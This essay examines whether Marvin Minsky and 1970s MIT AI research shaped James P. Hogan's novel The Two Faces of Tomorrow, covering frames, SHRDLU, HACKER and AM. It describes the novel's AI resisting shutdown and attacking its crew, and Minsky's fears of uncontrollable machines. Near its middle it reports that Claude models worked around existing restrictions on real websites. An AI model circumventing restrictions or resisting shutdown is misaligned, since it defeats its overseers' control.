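# Marvin Minsky and 1970s MIT AI Research as Influences on James P. Hogan

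## Hogan, his 1979 novel and his contacts with Minsky

James P. Hogan (1941–2010) was a London-born computer engineer and salesman who became a writer of hard science fiction, which tries to keep its science plausible. In his fourth novel, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), researchers put a learning computer in charge of a space station to find out whether people can still switch it off. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) helped found the field of artificial intelligence and spent most of his career working on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The two men knew each other by 1993, and Minsky advised Hogan on a later novel. The evidence that they were in contact in the 1970s, when Hogan wrote *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, is much weaker and consists mostly of the fact that both men then worked in or near Boston.

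### From Farnborough to Massachusetts

Hogan studied general engineering at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and then specialised in electronics and digital systems, according to *James P. Hogan*, a short biography from his publisher, Penguin Random House. He worked on control and instrumentation systems for laboratories and industry before moving into sales. By the mid-1970s he was travelling around Europe for firms that included Honeywell and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American maker of minicomputers, as he recalled in *James P. Hogan*, a profile in the magazine Strange Horizons. The systems he sold, some of which filled a room, were real-time computers, which read instruments and drive equipment while a process is running.

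His customers were physicists, chemists, astronomers and biologists. In *A Sure Bet* (1995), an interview for Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Hogan said that he had to understand the problem a scientist wanted to solve before he could work out what computer the scientist needed, and that he had to write his proposals in the customer's language. He told the society's founder, Michael Grossberg, in *The Hogan interview, part 2* (2023), that twenty years of this work had taught him how scientists go about theirs, and that most science fiction got this wrong.

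Hogan started writing because of Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He admired the film's technical detail but couldn't understand its ending, and he complained about it at work until a colleague bet him five pounds that he couldn't write something that made more sense. Others in the office joined the bet. When he had finished a manuscript, he asked around DEC for somebody who knew the science fiction trade, and people kept naming Ashley Grayson, a software support specialist in Massachusetts. Hogan gave Grayson the manuscript at a DEC sales meeting on Cape Cod in 1976 and flew home. About six weeks later, Judy-Lynn del Rey of Ballantine Books wrote to offer a contract. *Inherit the Stars* came out in 1977, and Hogan collected fifty pounds from his colleagues.

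In the middle of that year he moved to the United States, where DEC had given him a job training its sales staff in scientific and research uses of minicomputers. *James P. Hogan*, an entry in the science fiction fandom encyclopedia Fancyclopedia, places him in Boston. He left DEC at the end of 1979 to write full time. He later won the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award twice. Fancyclopedia also records that he took up pseudo-science and Holocaust denial in his later years.

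The first edition of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* appeared in June 1979, according to the bibliographic record at Author Wars. In questions to Hogan, Grossberg says he was finishing an earlier novel, *The Genesis Machine*, when he moved to America (which Grossberg misdates to 1979), and Hogan includes *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* among the books he took up next. Hogan therefore most likely wrote it between the summer of 1977 and early 1979, while he was working for DEC in Massachusetts and living within a few miles of MIT.

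### The novel

By the middle of the twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN runs much of the world's affairs. Its operators have added self-teaching programs, HESPER, which search for the best way to do whatever people ask. On the Moon, a request to clear away some unwanted rock leads to a bombardment, because the network finds this faster than sending earth-moving machines and lacks the common sense to reject it. The scientist Raymond Dyer is developing a research system, FISE, that is meant to acquire such common sense. But a network that learned so freely might also develop something like a survival instinct and turn against people, and nobody knows whether they could then control it. Dyer proposes testing this on a small, separate part of human society. His team gives a learning system named Spartacus control of a space station, Janus, along with drones it can use to act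 on its surroundings and extend itself. To save time, they build in the survival drive from the start, then deliberately attack the system to see how it responds and whether they can still shut it down. Much of this outline follows *未来の二つの顔* (Tani, 2015), a review that takes the novel's Japanese title as its own. Tani, an engineer at the electronics company NEC, recommended the book to young computer scientists as a story about machine learning.

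### Minsky and his laboratory

Minsky earned a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954. According to Discover, his dissertation analysed a "learning machine" meant to simulate the brain's network of neurons. He joined MIT in 1958 and co-founded its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1959, according to the Academy of Achievement, although Web of Stories dates the founding to 1970. The dates probably differ because a research group existed from 1959 and became a separate laboratory in 1970. Minsky wanted to know how a machine could acquire the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. In 1974 he proposed one answer, the frame, a way of storing what is typical of a familiar situation.

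Hogan's 1979 novel is about a network that lacks common sense and another machine that keeps learning. It touches on the same problems that occupied Minsky and his colleagues in the years just before Hogan wrote it. That overlap is the reason to suspect an influence, but other evidence is needed to show whether the two men were in contact at the time.

### Hogan's own statements

The best evidence of contact is a remark Hogan made in the 1995 Prometheus interview about *Realtime Interrupt*, his virtual reality novel due out that March. In the novel, a computer feeds artificial perceptions directly to the brain and intercepts the commands the brain sends to the limbs, so users need no helmets or gloves and cannot tell the simulation from the real world. Hogan said Minsky "helped out a lot with this one" and appears briefly in the story as himself by way of thanks.

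This is a first-hand statement by the person who received the help, made while the book was new, and there is no good reason to doubt it. It applies to one novel, written some fifteen years after *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. In the same conversation, Hogan readily credited other people. He called the roboticist Hans Moravec a valuable consultant on *The Immortality Option*, and said the physicist David Deutsch had revived his interest in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theme of the book he was then writing. That he did not also credit Minsky in connection with the 1979 novel is only weak evidence that there was nothing to credit, because the conversation was about his forthcoming books and the older one never came up.

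The front pages of Hogan's other books do not establish the link either. In 2015 Baen Books reprinted *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* and *Realtime Interrupt* in one volume, *Cyber Rogues*. Its copyright page does not thank Minsky, but this is weak evidence because authors usually put their thanks elsewhere. Readers who know that Minsky helped with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* may mistakenly assume that he also helped with *Realtime Interrupt*. Hogan's collection *Minds, Machines, and Evolution* (1988) is dedicated to a grandson, and the preface to the 1999 reissue discusses only how the reissue came about.

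*Mind Matters* (1998), Hogan's non-fiction survey of artificial intelligence, is more informative. According to the jacket text in Open Library's *Mind Matters* entry, its history runs from the cybernetics of the 1940s, through computers and robot prototypes from Carnegie Mellon and MIT, to the chess machine Deep Blue. Publishers Weekly's *Mind Matters* review points out that Hogan wrote it before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In a review for the Prometheus newsletter, Fran Van Cleave (1998) singled out the book's discussion of how hard it is to program common-sense meanings, and reported that Hogan there paraphrases Minsky as saying that people can program machines to use inconsistent or defective logic, and probably have to if they want the machines to be smart. Van Cleave added that such a machine gains heuristics, the rules of thumb needed in real life, but will be wrong about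 as often as people are.

By the later 1990s Hogan knew Minsky's position on common sense well enough to restate it for a general reader. Common sense is also central to the plot of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, which suggests that Minsky may have influenced the novel. But anyone writing a history of artificial intelligence in 1996 would have had to read Minsky, and by then Hogan could also have asked him in person. Hogan's history is therefore good evidence of what he had absorbed by his mid-fifties, but provides very little evidence of what he had read at thirty-seven.

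### A meeting in Minsky's living room

In *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, Dave Truesdale (1993) talks to Hogan at a convention in Kansas City at the end of May 1993. The magazine *Tangent* printed the conversation that summer. Truesdale's introduction describes Hogan presenting Minsky with a different way of connecting a person to a virtual reality, which he had come up with for *Realtime Interrupt*. According to Truesdale, Minsky paced back and forth across his living room with a fierce light in his eyes, then stopped and exclaimed, "By God, Hogan, this just might work!"

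The exact wording of Minsky's reply is not very reliable. Truesdale was not in the living room. He heard the story from Hogan and retold it in his own words, and both men enjoyed a good story. Truesdale also says that he and Hogan nearly finished a bottle of Irish whiskey over several hours, and that he had promised to make them both sound brilliant in the transcript.

Hogan's own remark two years later does, however, support the substance. He also told Truesdale that he had just finished *Realtime Interrupt*, so Minsky probably heard the idea while the book was still in progress, in 1993 or somewhat earlier. People don't usually pitch plot devices in a stranger's living room, so the two may well have known each other before then, though Truesdale doesn't indicate for how long. His anecdote shows that Hogan and Minsky were on familiar terms fourteen years after *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*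 appeared, but not that they were while Hogan was writing it.

### Boston in the late 1970s

The evidence for contact with Minsky in the 1970s is only circumstantial, though some of it is good. Hogan's job at DEC was to teach salespeople how laboratories could use minicomputers, and he worked in a city with many laboratories. Grayson, who had already done him a large favour, worked for DEC in the same state, went to science fiction conventions and knew editors. Hogan told Strange Horizons that after *Inherit the Stars* came out, he began hearing from readers including Carl Sagan, Isaac Asimov and other "science professionals". With readers like these, even a new writer would not have found it hard to get an appointment at MIT.

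Minsky, for his part, liked science fiction and the people who wrote it:

- He advised Kubrick on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible by the year 2001, as SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin* entry records.
- He wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, which appears in the list of his writings that he kept at MIT.
- He wrote a novel with his old friend Harry Harrison about a hacker who builds the first AI with a human-like mind. In a note to Harrison and Minsky's *The Turing Option* (1992) he explained that Harrison drafted the action and he supplied the technical matter.
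- In March 1993 he discussed artificial intelligence with two scientists who also wrote fiction, in a magazine forum that its editor, Scott Edelman, later reposted in his memory.
- As late as 2008 he gave the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2008), in *Visiting MIT and Marvin Minsky*, a three-hour tour and lunch.

All but one of these examples date from after 1979. The exception is *2001*, the film that provoked Hogan into writing, and by coincidence Minsky had advised on it. The connection is easy to overstate, because Minsky's advice concerned the computer, HAL, and the part that annoyed Hogan was the last, after HAL has gone, with its "babies in bubbles and old men dropping teacups". The book that came out of the bet was a scientific mystery that starts on the Moon.

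These circumstances show that Hogan could easily have met Minsky, but not that he did. Whether or not they met, DEC would have sent Hogan to Massachusetts, Grayson would have known the right editor, and Minsky would have talked to Kubrick. Thousands of other people who worked with computers around Boston in 1978 had the same opportunities. Hogan also didn't need to meet Minsky to be influenced by him, because Minsky and his colleagues published their ideas. An engineer interested in the subject could have picked them up from print, or second hand from his own customers and colleagues.

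### Why Hogan wrote the book

Hogan did not mention Minsky when he explained why he wrote *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. Grossberg asked him how he had decided what to write after *The Genesis Machine*. Hogan replied that he wanted several books behind him before he gave up his job, and that he planned them while exchanging letters with del Rey. The next ones were a sequel to *Inherit the Stars*, a time-travel novel and a novel about artificial intelligence. Every science fiction writer, he added, "has to write a time-travel story and an artificial-intelligence book". Elsewhere in the same interview (Grossberg, *The Hogan Interview, part 6*), Grossberg asked what had interested him about artificial intelligence. Hogan named no researcher, but the question was about *Code of the Lifemaker*, a 1983 novel that he described as almost a tongue-in-cheek spoof.

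His remark to Grossberg deserves more weight than anything inferred from Boston geography, since it comes from the author and concerns this book. But it is a quip he made many years later, and he enjoyed telling stories at his own expense. It also explains only why he chose the subject. A writer can take up artificial intelligence because it is expected in the genre, and then go to the nearest expert for the substance. Hogan did much the same with *Realtime Interrupt*. For *The Proteus Operation*, a novel about the Second World War, he told Truesdale that he had spent a year and a half on research between writing the prologue and the first chapter, and had used about five per cent of it.

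The novel's machinery may have a more ordinary source in Hogan's own trade. He had spent years working with computers that control equipment directly, and knew what it takes to tell such a system exactly what one wants. TITAN is a real-time control system on the scale of a planet, and the accident on the Moon is the kind of failure a control engineer would think of, in which the system does what the operator asked for but the operator forgot to say what it must not do. Tani, who has worked in computing research, attributes Hogan's carefully built worlds and step-by-step problem-solving to Hogan's time at DEC, and does not mention MIT. Hogan's trade accounts well for a machine that obeys too literally, but less well for Dyer's solution of having a machine learn common sense in a simulated world, since nothing DEC sold to physicists and chemists in the 1970s did that.

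## Common-sense knowledge in MIT research and in the novel

Researchers at MIT, on the other hand, had been running programs inside simulated worlds since the late 1960s, partly because the real world was so difficult for them. Computers could already solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when groups at MIT and Stanford connected them to cameras and robot arms, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Hans Moravec (1995) judged them much worse at this than a six-month-old child.

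Reasoning programs had a similar weakness. Minsky (1974) observed in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* that they often did very well on hard puzzles when given just enough information for the solution, but that this success seldom carried over to larger domains. A person solving a puzzle also draws on thousands of facts that the puzzle leaves out. By the early 1970s, several people at Minsky's laboratory were working on how to give those facts to a machine.

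### SHRDLU and the toy blocks

Terry Winograd built the program SHRDLU for his MIT doctoral thesis, which he finished in 1971. A user typed English sentences, and a simulated robot arm on a screen moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table. If the user asked for a red block with a green one on top, the program first found somewhere to put the green one. It could also explain why it had made a move, tracing each step to the one it served, back to the user's original request. A user could define a "steeple" as a particular stack of blocks and then tell the program to build one.

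All this worked because Winograd had given SHRDLU complete knowledge of a microworld, a small, simplified setting. Its database recorded the shape, colour, size and position of every object. If the database had no record of anything on top of a block, nothing was on top of that block, and the arm could go ahead. The blocks never slipped or broke, and nobody else could move them.

The same sentences are harder to interpret outside the microworld. Minsky asked what "big" means in a request to pick up the big red block. If weight matters, the biggest block is the heaviest, but for somebody propping up a window it is the longest. SHRDLU's microworld had no windows, so the program did not have to distinguish between these meanings. Winograd could have added a window, but then the program would also have needed information about how much a window weighs and why anyone would want it open. His method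 required all such facts, which nobody has outside a microworld.

SHRDLU ran on a DEC computer, as much American AI research did, so Hogan could easily have heard of it at work.

### A silent piggy bank

In *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, Charniak (1972) asked how a person answers questions about a children's story, and proposed a model that relates the story to background knowledge of the world. Minsky advised the doctoral thesis in which Charniak developed the model, and later used one of its stories in his own paper.

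In this story, Jane is going to Jack's birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand at once that she has no money for the kite. To infer this, they need to know that guests bring presents to a birthday party, that presents usually cost money, that children keep money in piggy banks and that coins rattle. The lines about the kite and the bank state none of this and, as Minsky pointed out, don't even contain the words "present" or "money".

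Charniak proposed attaching small routines, called demons, to concepts. The concept of a present would activate a demon that looked for anything to do with money, and the concept of a piggy bank would supply another that inferred from the silence that the bank was empty. A friend then tells Jane that Jack already has a kite, and that he will make her take it back. "It" refers to the kite Jane would give him, although the friend has mentioned only the one he already has. Grammar isn't enough to work this out. The reader has to know that people return unwanted presents to the shop, so Charniak proposed a rule for that as well.

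Every new story seems to need more rules of this kind. Charniak's thesis was a study rather than a finished program, and Minsky noted that without a large simulation it couldn't show how many such inferences ordinary reading takes. Others at MIT narrowed the subject. *Infants in Children Stories* (Meyer, 1972), for example, proposed a similar system for stories about infants.

### Minsky's frames

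Minsky adopted many of Charniak's ideas but wanted larger units than single facts and rules. He called these units frames. Each frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as a living room or a child's party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation. The lower levels contain slots, which Minsky also called terminals. A slot can require that whatever fills it be, for example, a person or an object of sufficient value. Most slots start with a default, a typical value that the system assumes until it finds a better one.

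In Minsky's frame for an American birthday party, guests wear their Sunday best, play hide and seek, and eat cake, ice cream and hot dogs. The slot for the present has conditions (it must please the host, and somebody must buy and wrap it) but no default. The empty slot therefore raises a question, and Jane wonders whether Jack will like the kite. Minsky suggested that a frame's slots are the questions that usually come up in the situation. Frames also fit inside one another, so the party meal takes the place of lunch in the frame for the day. Minsky remembered a child who did not realise this and, full of party food, asked when he would get lunch.

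Often a default turns out to be wrong, and the system replaces it. If a guest arrives in jeans, "jeans" replaces "Sunday best". A value that breaks one of the slot's conditions is harder to handle, and Minsky proposed several responses. The system can look for an excuse. For example, a table with three visible legs may have a chair in front of the fourth, and a chair that is much too small may be a toy. If it finds no excuse, it can use the mismatch to find a better frame, so that a "chair" with no back leads to the frame for a table or bench. If nothing in memory fits and the matter is important enough, it adapts the best frame it has and keeps the result for future use.

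This was a proposal for a theory, and Minsky apologised for its gaps. He often described a structure without the process that would use it, and he said the basic idea was not particularly original. The proposal still attracted followers at MIT. One of them, Gregory Clemenson, wrote a working paper for the laboratory called *A Birthday Party Frame System*. From 1975, two years before Hogan moved to Massachusetts, readers outside MIT could find Minsky's paper in a book on computer vision.

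### The accident on the Moon

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* opens with a survey crew on the Moon that needs a ridge removed for an engineering project. The crew sends its survey data to TITAN, where HESPER looks for the best way to do the job. HESPER finds that the mass driver, a launcher that normally throws mined material into space, would be faster than the earth-moving machines people would expect it to use. It aims the launcher at the ridge and fires without checking with anyone. The bombardment removes the ridge and nearly kills the crew.

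Accounts of the request differ. Tani describes an instruction to remove the rock, but in a plot summary on Daily Kos, an American political website, the crew only asks what resources are available. In that version, HESPER treats a question as an order and then chooses a lethal way to carry it out, both mistakes that a human foreman would be unlikely to make.

Tani quotes Dyer as explaining that any problem is easy to solve if there are no constraints on the solution. For example, one sure way to get rid of a cat's fleas is to throw the cat into an incinerator. No owner would think to specify that the cat must survive.

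Tani also spells out HESPER's name, Heuristic Self-Programming Extendable Routine. The name sounds like an MIT thesis title, but HAL in *2001* has "heuristic" in its name too, so the vocabulary is weak evidence of where Hogan got his ideas.

### A planning problem with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one missing constraint. Suppose a crew of five is working beside the ridge, and the system can choose between two plans.

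| Plan | Hours to clear the ridge | People in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-moving machines | 480 | 0 |
| Mass driver | 2 | 5 |

If the system's only instruction is to clear the ridge in the shortest time, it doesn't use the last column and picks the mass driver, which is 240 times faster. Adding the constraint that nobody may be put in danger rules out the mass driver and leaves the machines. A better planner might then find a third plan, spending six hours moving the crew away and two hours on the bombardment. That takes eight hours and endangers nobody, so the constraint adds six hours instead of 478.

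Designers might prefer a penalty to an outright ban. Suppose each person in danger adds *w* hours to a plan's total. With only the original two plans available, the total is 480 hours for the machines and 2 + 5*w* for the mass driver, so the system still chooses the mass driver whenever *w* is below 95.6. A penalty of three days per person may look severe to the designer, but the system would still bombard the crew.

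Now suppose the system has a frame for clearing a site, with a slot for people nearby and the default "people may be present". The mass-driver plan requires that slot to contain "nobody". Because the default doesn't meet this requirement, the system follows the advice stored with the frame, checking where the crew is and asking it to move. Even if nobody remembers to report that the crew is at the ridge, the system can't go ahead until somebody confirms that the crew isn't there.

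SHRDLU's way of reasoning would produce the opposite result, because in a microworld no record of a person means no person. Minsky discussed a similar problem with crossing a road. A machine can't wait for proof that no car is coming, since there usually isn't any. It can instead try to prove that a car *is* coming, and cross if the attempt fails. That is reasonable for somebody who has just looked both ways, but on the Moon the same reasoning could kill a crew whose position nobody had entered. But a system that assumed there were people everywhere would never move any rock, and Minsky warned that one can do nothing if "paralyzed by fear". The right default depends on the consequences of a mistake, and judging those also takes common sense.

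Even a well-chosen default covers only one danger. With the crew out of the way, the bombardment might still cut a buried cable or wreck a vehicle left behind. Minsky asked whether the world is regular enough for people to prepare the right questions for each situation in advance, and answered that we expect many of them but surely not all. He also thought formal logic was badly suited to the job, because adding an axiom can only allow more conclusions, and HESPER needed a way to block one.

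### Hector and the egg

Dyer's answer, FISE, is to have a machine learn these things instead of having people list them. Tani expands the name as "Functional Integrations using Simulated Environment". Computers in Dyer's university laboratory run a simulated version of the real world, and Dyer's team tests how well they can teach programs to act there safely and predictably. Daily Kos describes the problem as how a machine can learn what people learn while growing up, without the evolution that prepared human nervous systems to learn it.

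In one scene, a FISE program called Hector tries to fry an egg. A reviewer on the book site LibraryThing loved the scene for showing the difference between intelligence and common sense, and another described Hector's problem as the "unspoken constraints" on how a computer may solve a problem. For example, people who ask for a fried egg don't add that the cook should keep the shell out of the pan and turn off the stove afterwards. A program that plans very well can still get both wrong. Such mistakes do no harm in a simulation, and the researchers can correct them before the program controls anything real. Hector also has a dog, which he protects, and the second reviewer saw this as a hint of how the novel ends.

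In 1972 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proposed dividing knowledge into microworlds, and Hogan's egg and stove would have made a good one. Hogan shared their willingness to start small, but he differed from most of the laboratory's work on where the facts would come from. FISE is meant to learn its facts by acting in its world, whereas Winograd wrote SHRDLU's facts into the program and Charniak devised his demons one at a time. Minsky suggested that a system could adapt its frames through experience, but he left the mechanism largely open, and in practice people mostly wrote frames by hand. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman had written programs at MIT that learned, but within much narrower limits than FISE.

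Hogan's approach also has a weakness, because a simulated world contains only what its programmers put into it. If they leave out fire, Hector will never learn about unattended stoves. The programmers have to write a world instead of rules. That is still progress, because a few laws about heat can produce accidents that nobody thought to list. But if the programmers forget mass drivers, FISE will know nothing about them. For the test on Janus, Dyer uses what Tani calls a super-simulator, with real people in it.

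The lunar accident could have come from almost anywhere, since stories about servants who obey too literally go back at least to the sorcerer's apprentice. FISE's simulated world resembles the work at MIT more specifically. A more direct sign of Minsky's influence comes from the LibraryThing reviewer who wrote about unspoken constraints. Recording reactions from 1991, the reviewer mentioned "acknowledgements to Marvin Minsky" and found the explanation of TITAN reminiscent of Minsky's society of mind, a theory in which intelligence arises from many simple, unintelligent parts. *Realtime Interrupt* didn't come out until 1995, so the reviewer can't have been thinking of Hogan's thanks in that book. This evidence is second-hand, and an author can acknowledge someone's writings without having met them. It is still better evidence of Minsky's influence on the 1979 novel than the fact that both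 men worked around Boston.

### Inconsistent and defective logic

Hogan returned to the subject in *Mind Matters*, where, in a passage Van Cleave quotes, he paraphrased Minsky as saying that smart machines need "inconsistent or defective logic". Both adjectives have counterparts in Minsky's 1974 paper, where he wrote that he did not consider consistency "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system", and that thinking begins with "defective networks" that people refine slowly, if at all.

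Minsky's example was the word "near". If A is near B and B is near C, it is usually safe to conclude that A is near C. But applying this rule without limit would make everything near everything else. A strict logician would have to repair the rule or give it up, but ordinary people keep it and stop applying it after a few steps. Minsky told of a famous mathematician who, when warned that one more logical step would lead to a paradox, replied that he would not take that step. Defaults work in much the same way. "Guests wear their Sunday best" is false at many parties, but a system that refused to make such assumptions would understand very few stories.

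In the novel, HESPER has the opposite fault. Its plan for the ridge is, as a LibraryThing reviewer put it, logical but not reasonable. Hogan's paraphrase is close enough to the 1974 paper to suggest that he had read it, or something based on it, by the late 1990s. But Minsky kept making the argument for years, so the passage can't show whether Hogan knew it when he invented HESPER.

### Everyday knowledge in today's models

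Minsky, Charniak and Hogan's Dr Dyer all believed that machines behaved foolishly because they lacked everyday knowledge. Language models have since acquired a great deal of it, mostly from text rather than from hand-built frames or simulations. A current model can explain why it is bad news that Jane's piggy bank is silent, and why a cat should not be put in an incinerator. Yet AI agents, which act on computers and websites as well as answering questions, still reach their goals in ways that nobody wanted. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. HESPER nearly killed the crew because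 nobody had given it the relevant constraint, whereas in most of the cases Anthropic described, Claude worked around a restriction that was already in place instead of stopping.

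## Learning and growing competence, from 1970s programs to Spartacus

Dyer's plan needs a machine that can learn for itself. By the time Hogan started the novel, two MIT doctoral students, Patrick Winston in 1970 and Gerald Sussman in 1973, had written programs that did this in a world of toy blocks. In 1976, Douglas Lenat at Stanford wrote a third, which explored elementary mathematics. All three improved at some task as they ran, but none came close to Spartacus, which begins as a space station's caretaker and later fights the people aboard for control of it.

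### Winston's arches

Winston's program learned what an arch is from examples that a teacher chose. It turned each line drawing into a description of the objects, their shapes and how they were arranged. The first drawing showed two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The program couldn't determine from that drawing alone which details mattered, such as whether the top had to be a brick or whether the uprights could touch.

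The teacher settled such questions mainly with near misses, structures that fail to be arches because of one small difference.

| What the teacher showed | Label | Effect on the description |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright bricks with a third across them | Arch | Becomes the first description |
| The same bricks, with the third on the ground | Not an arch | The uprights *must* support the top |
| The same bricks, with the uprights pushed together | Not an arch | The uprights *must not* touch |
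| Two upright bricks with a wedge across them | Arch | The top can be a brick or a similar shape |

A near miss works because it differs from an arch in only one way. If the third brick had been on the ground and the uprights had also touched, the program could not have determined which fault kept the structure from being an arch. The teacher therefore had to understand arches already and see where the program's description was still too loose. The program could also learn only what it had terms for. Winston gave it relations such as "supports" and "touches" but none for danger, so no series of drawings could have taught it that an arch was about to fall on someone.

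### HACKER builds a tower

Sussman's program, HACKER, learned from its own mistakes. It wrote short programs to move blocks with a simulated hand, ran them and patched them when they failed. Sussman (1973) explains in *Progress Report* that he based this on his own experience that a programmer hardly ever starts from nothing, but instead changes a program that almost fits.

The hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the user asks for A on B and B on C. HACKER's standard trick for a two-part goal is to achieve the parts in the order given and protect each result so that later steps can't undo it. It therefore plans to put A on B, protect that, and then put B on C.

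The plan fails at the second step. To lift B, the hand must first take A off it, and the protection prevents this. An error message identifies the protection, and HACKER works back through its steps to find one it could have done differently. Moving A anywhere would take it off B, and the hand can't lift B while A is on it. The only free choice was the order of the two goals, so HACKER swaps them. It puts B on C, then A on B, which completes the tower.

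Sussman had not yet coded the debugging knowledge when he wrote this report, so the tower example illustrated a design. His doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), followed in August and added the last step, in which HACKER may generalise a new program and store it in an "Answer Library", where it looks first when given the next problem.

HACKER could also improve a program that already worked. In another of Sussman's examples, blocks A and B both have to go on top of block C. HACKER puts A in the middle, which leaves no room for B, so it pushes A to the edge. It then detects that it has moved A twice in a row, and edits the original instruction so that A goes to the right place the first time.

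Swapping the order of two goals doesn't help when neither order works. If C starts on top of A, building either half of the tower first gets in the way of the other half. The hand has to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which mixes steps from both goals. Researchers still call this problem the Sussman anomaly. Sussman hoped that about fifty coding tricks would cover almost everything a programmer knows, but he had to supply those tricks himself, along with the laws of the blocks world, in which only the hand moves anything.

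### AM runs out of ideas

Lenat's program, AM, looked for interesting mathematics without a teacher or a problem to solve. It began with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, but nothing about numbers or proof. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) described each concept as a frame-like structure with about 25 slots, most of them blank. Some 250 heuristics suggested which slot to fill next and how. AM kept a list of possible tasks with the reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the one with the best reasons.

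This took AM surprisingly far. When it looked for pairs of equal sets, it found so few that it loosened the test to accept any two sets of the same size, which is close to the idea of a number. After it found multiplication, a heuristic for examining the inverse of an interesting operation led it to divisors. Another heuristic, for examining extreme cases, led it to numbers with as few divisors as possible, and so to the primes, such as 7, which has only 1 and itself as divisors. AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way.

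Mathematicians had known all this for centuries. Lenat reported that AM found nothing new to mathematics on its own, though it inspired a couple of small new results. Lenat and Brown later argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM stopped making progress because it could open up new fields but could not discover powerful new heuristics for exploring them, so it had to rely on the ones Lenat had written for the old fields. AM made new concepts by changing short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Because LISP is so close to mathematics, the changed code often represented another useful concept. When Lenat's team made the same kinds of changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless.

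AM was not MIT work, and there is no evidence that Hogan knew of it. However, it attracted attention at MIT, where Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

All three programs depended on ideas that a person had put in beforehand: Winston's relations, Sussman's tricks and Lenat's heuristics. The programs could combine these ideas in new ways, but none could keep adding to them by itself. A system that learns without a fixed limit would have to do that.

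### Minsky's forecast in Life

Researchers expected far more of machines than the programs of the time could do. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 article in Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then "educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level within months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked estimated fifteen years instead, but he wrote that all of them expected such a machine.

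The quotation calls for some caution because it comes from a journalist's account of a conversation, in an article that gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The article also shows how little computers could understand at the time. That autumn, Minsky and Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

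Whatever Minsky's exact words, the machine had not appeared by the end of 1978, and Hogan set his novel in the middle of the twenty-first century. Hogan was closer to the article about control. Darrach reported that researchers at Project MAC, the MIT computing programme to which Minsky belonged, expected a computer that could program computers to lead before long to one that could design a more intelligent computer, and so on indefinitely. Minsky feared that this process could get out of control. He did not think people could simply switch off a system that ran a country's economy, because that would be "like cutting off its food supply". He and Papert believed that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything society needs to survive.

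That is very nearly Dyer's reasoning for the Janus experiment, and a closer match than anything in the blocks programs. Life had millions of readers, but Hogan was living in England in 1970, and there is no evidence that he saw the article. The worry was also older than Minsky's interview, since the British statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would need to keep it under control.

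### The society of mind

Minsky and Papert were meanwhile developing a less dramatic theory of how a mind grows. Minsky writes in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* that they ran the laboratory jointly for a decade and worked especially closely on robots that could see and handle objects. Papert had come to MIT after five years with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops. The theory, which Minsky called the society of mind, drew on both the robot work and the study of children. In it, a part of the mind that builds towers, for example, calls on other parts that find a block, grasp it and put it down. None of these parts understands towers, and the simplest understand almost nothing.

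On this view, a mind often improves by reorganising what it already has. In one of Piaget's experiments, an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, and a young child says there is now more water. Minsky and Papert supposed that the child already has one part that compares heights and another that compares widths. The child still lacks a manager, another part that detects when the two comparisons conflict and stops either from deciding the answer alone. The child can acquire this manager without learning anything new about water.

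Minsky published a sketch of the theory in 1977 and the full book in 1986. The book was well known by 1991, when the LibraryThing reviewer found TITAN reminiscent of it. The reviewer may have seen a resemblance that Hogan never intended, though the sketch appeared early enough for him to have used it.

### Spartacus on Janus

Spartacus starts with a survival drive, which neither Winston nor Sussman gave their programs. Daily Kos describes Dyer's team as working on ways to program useful "instincts" into computers, and this drive is one of them. Spartacus uses the built-in drive to judge everything else, so whatever keeps the system running is good and whatever interrupts it is bad. HACKER's protections also marked what it should not disturb, but HACKER dropped them once the tower was finished, and it never protected itself.

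The survival drive has no clear source at MIT. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots already had to protect their own existence, as long as this didn't conflict with human safety or orders. The closest real program in Darrach's article was Aldous, written by the psychologist John Loehlin at the University of Texas. It simulated a personality that approached out of love, withdrew out of fear and attacked out of anger. A review on the site SFBook summarises the novel's premise as the idea that real intelligence probably brings self-awareness, which probably brings a survival instinct. The novel's experiment can't test this premise, because Dyer's team builds in the survival instinct.

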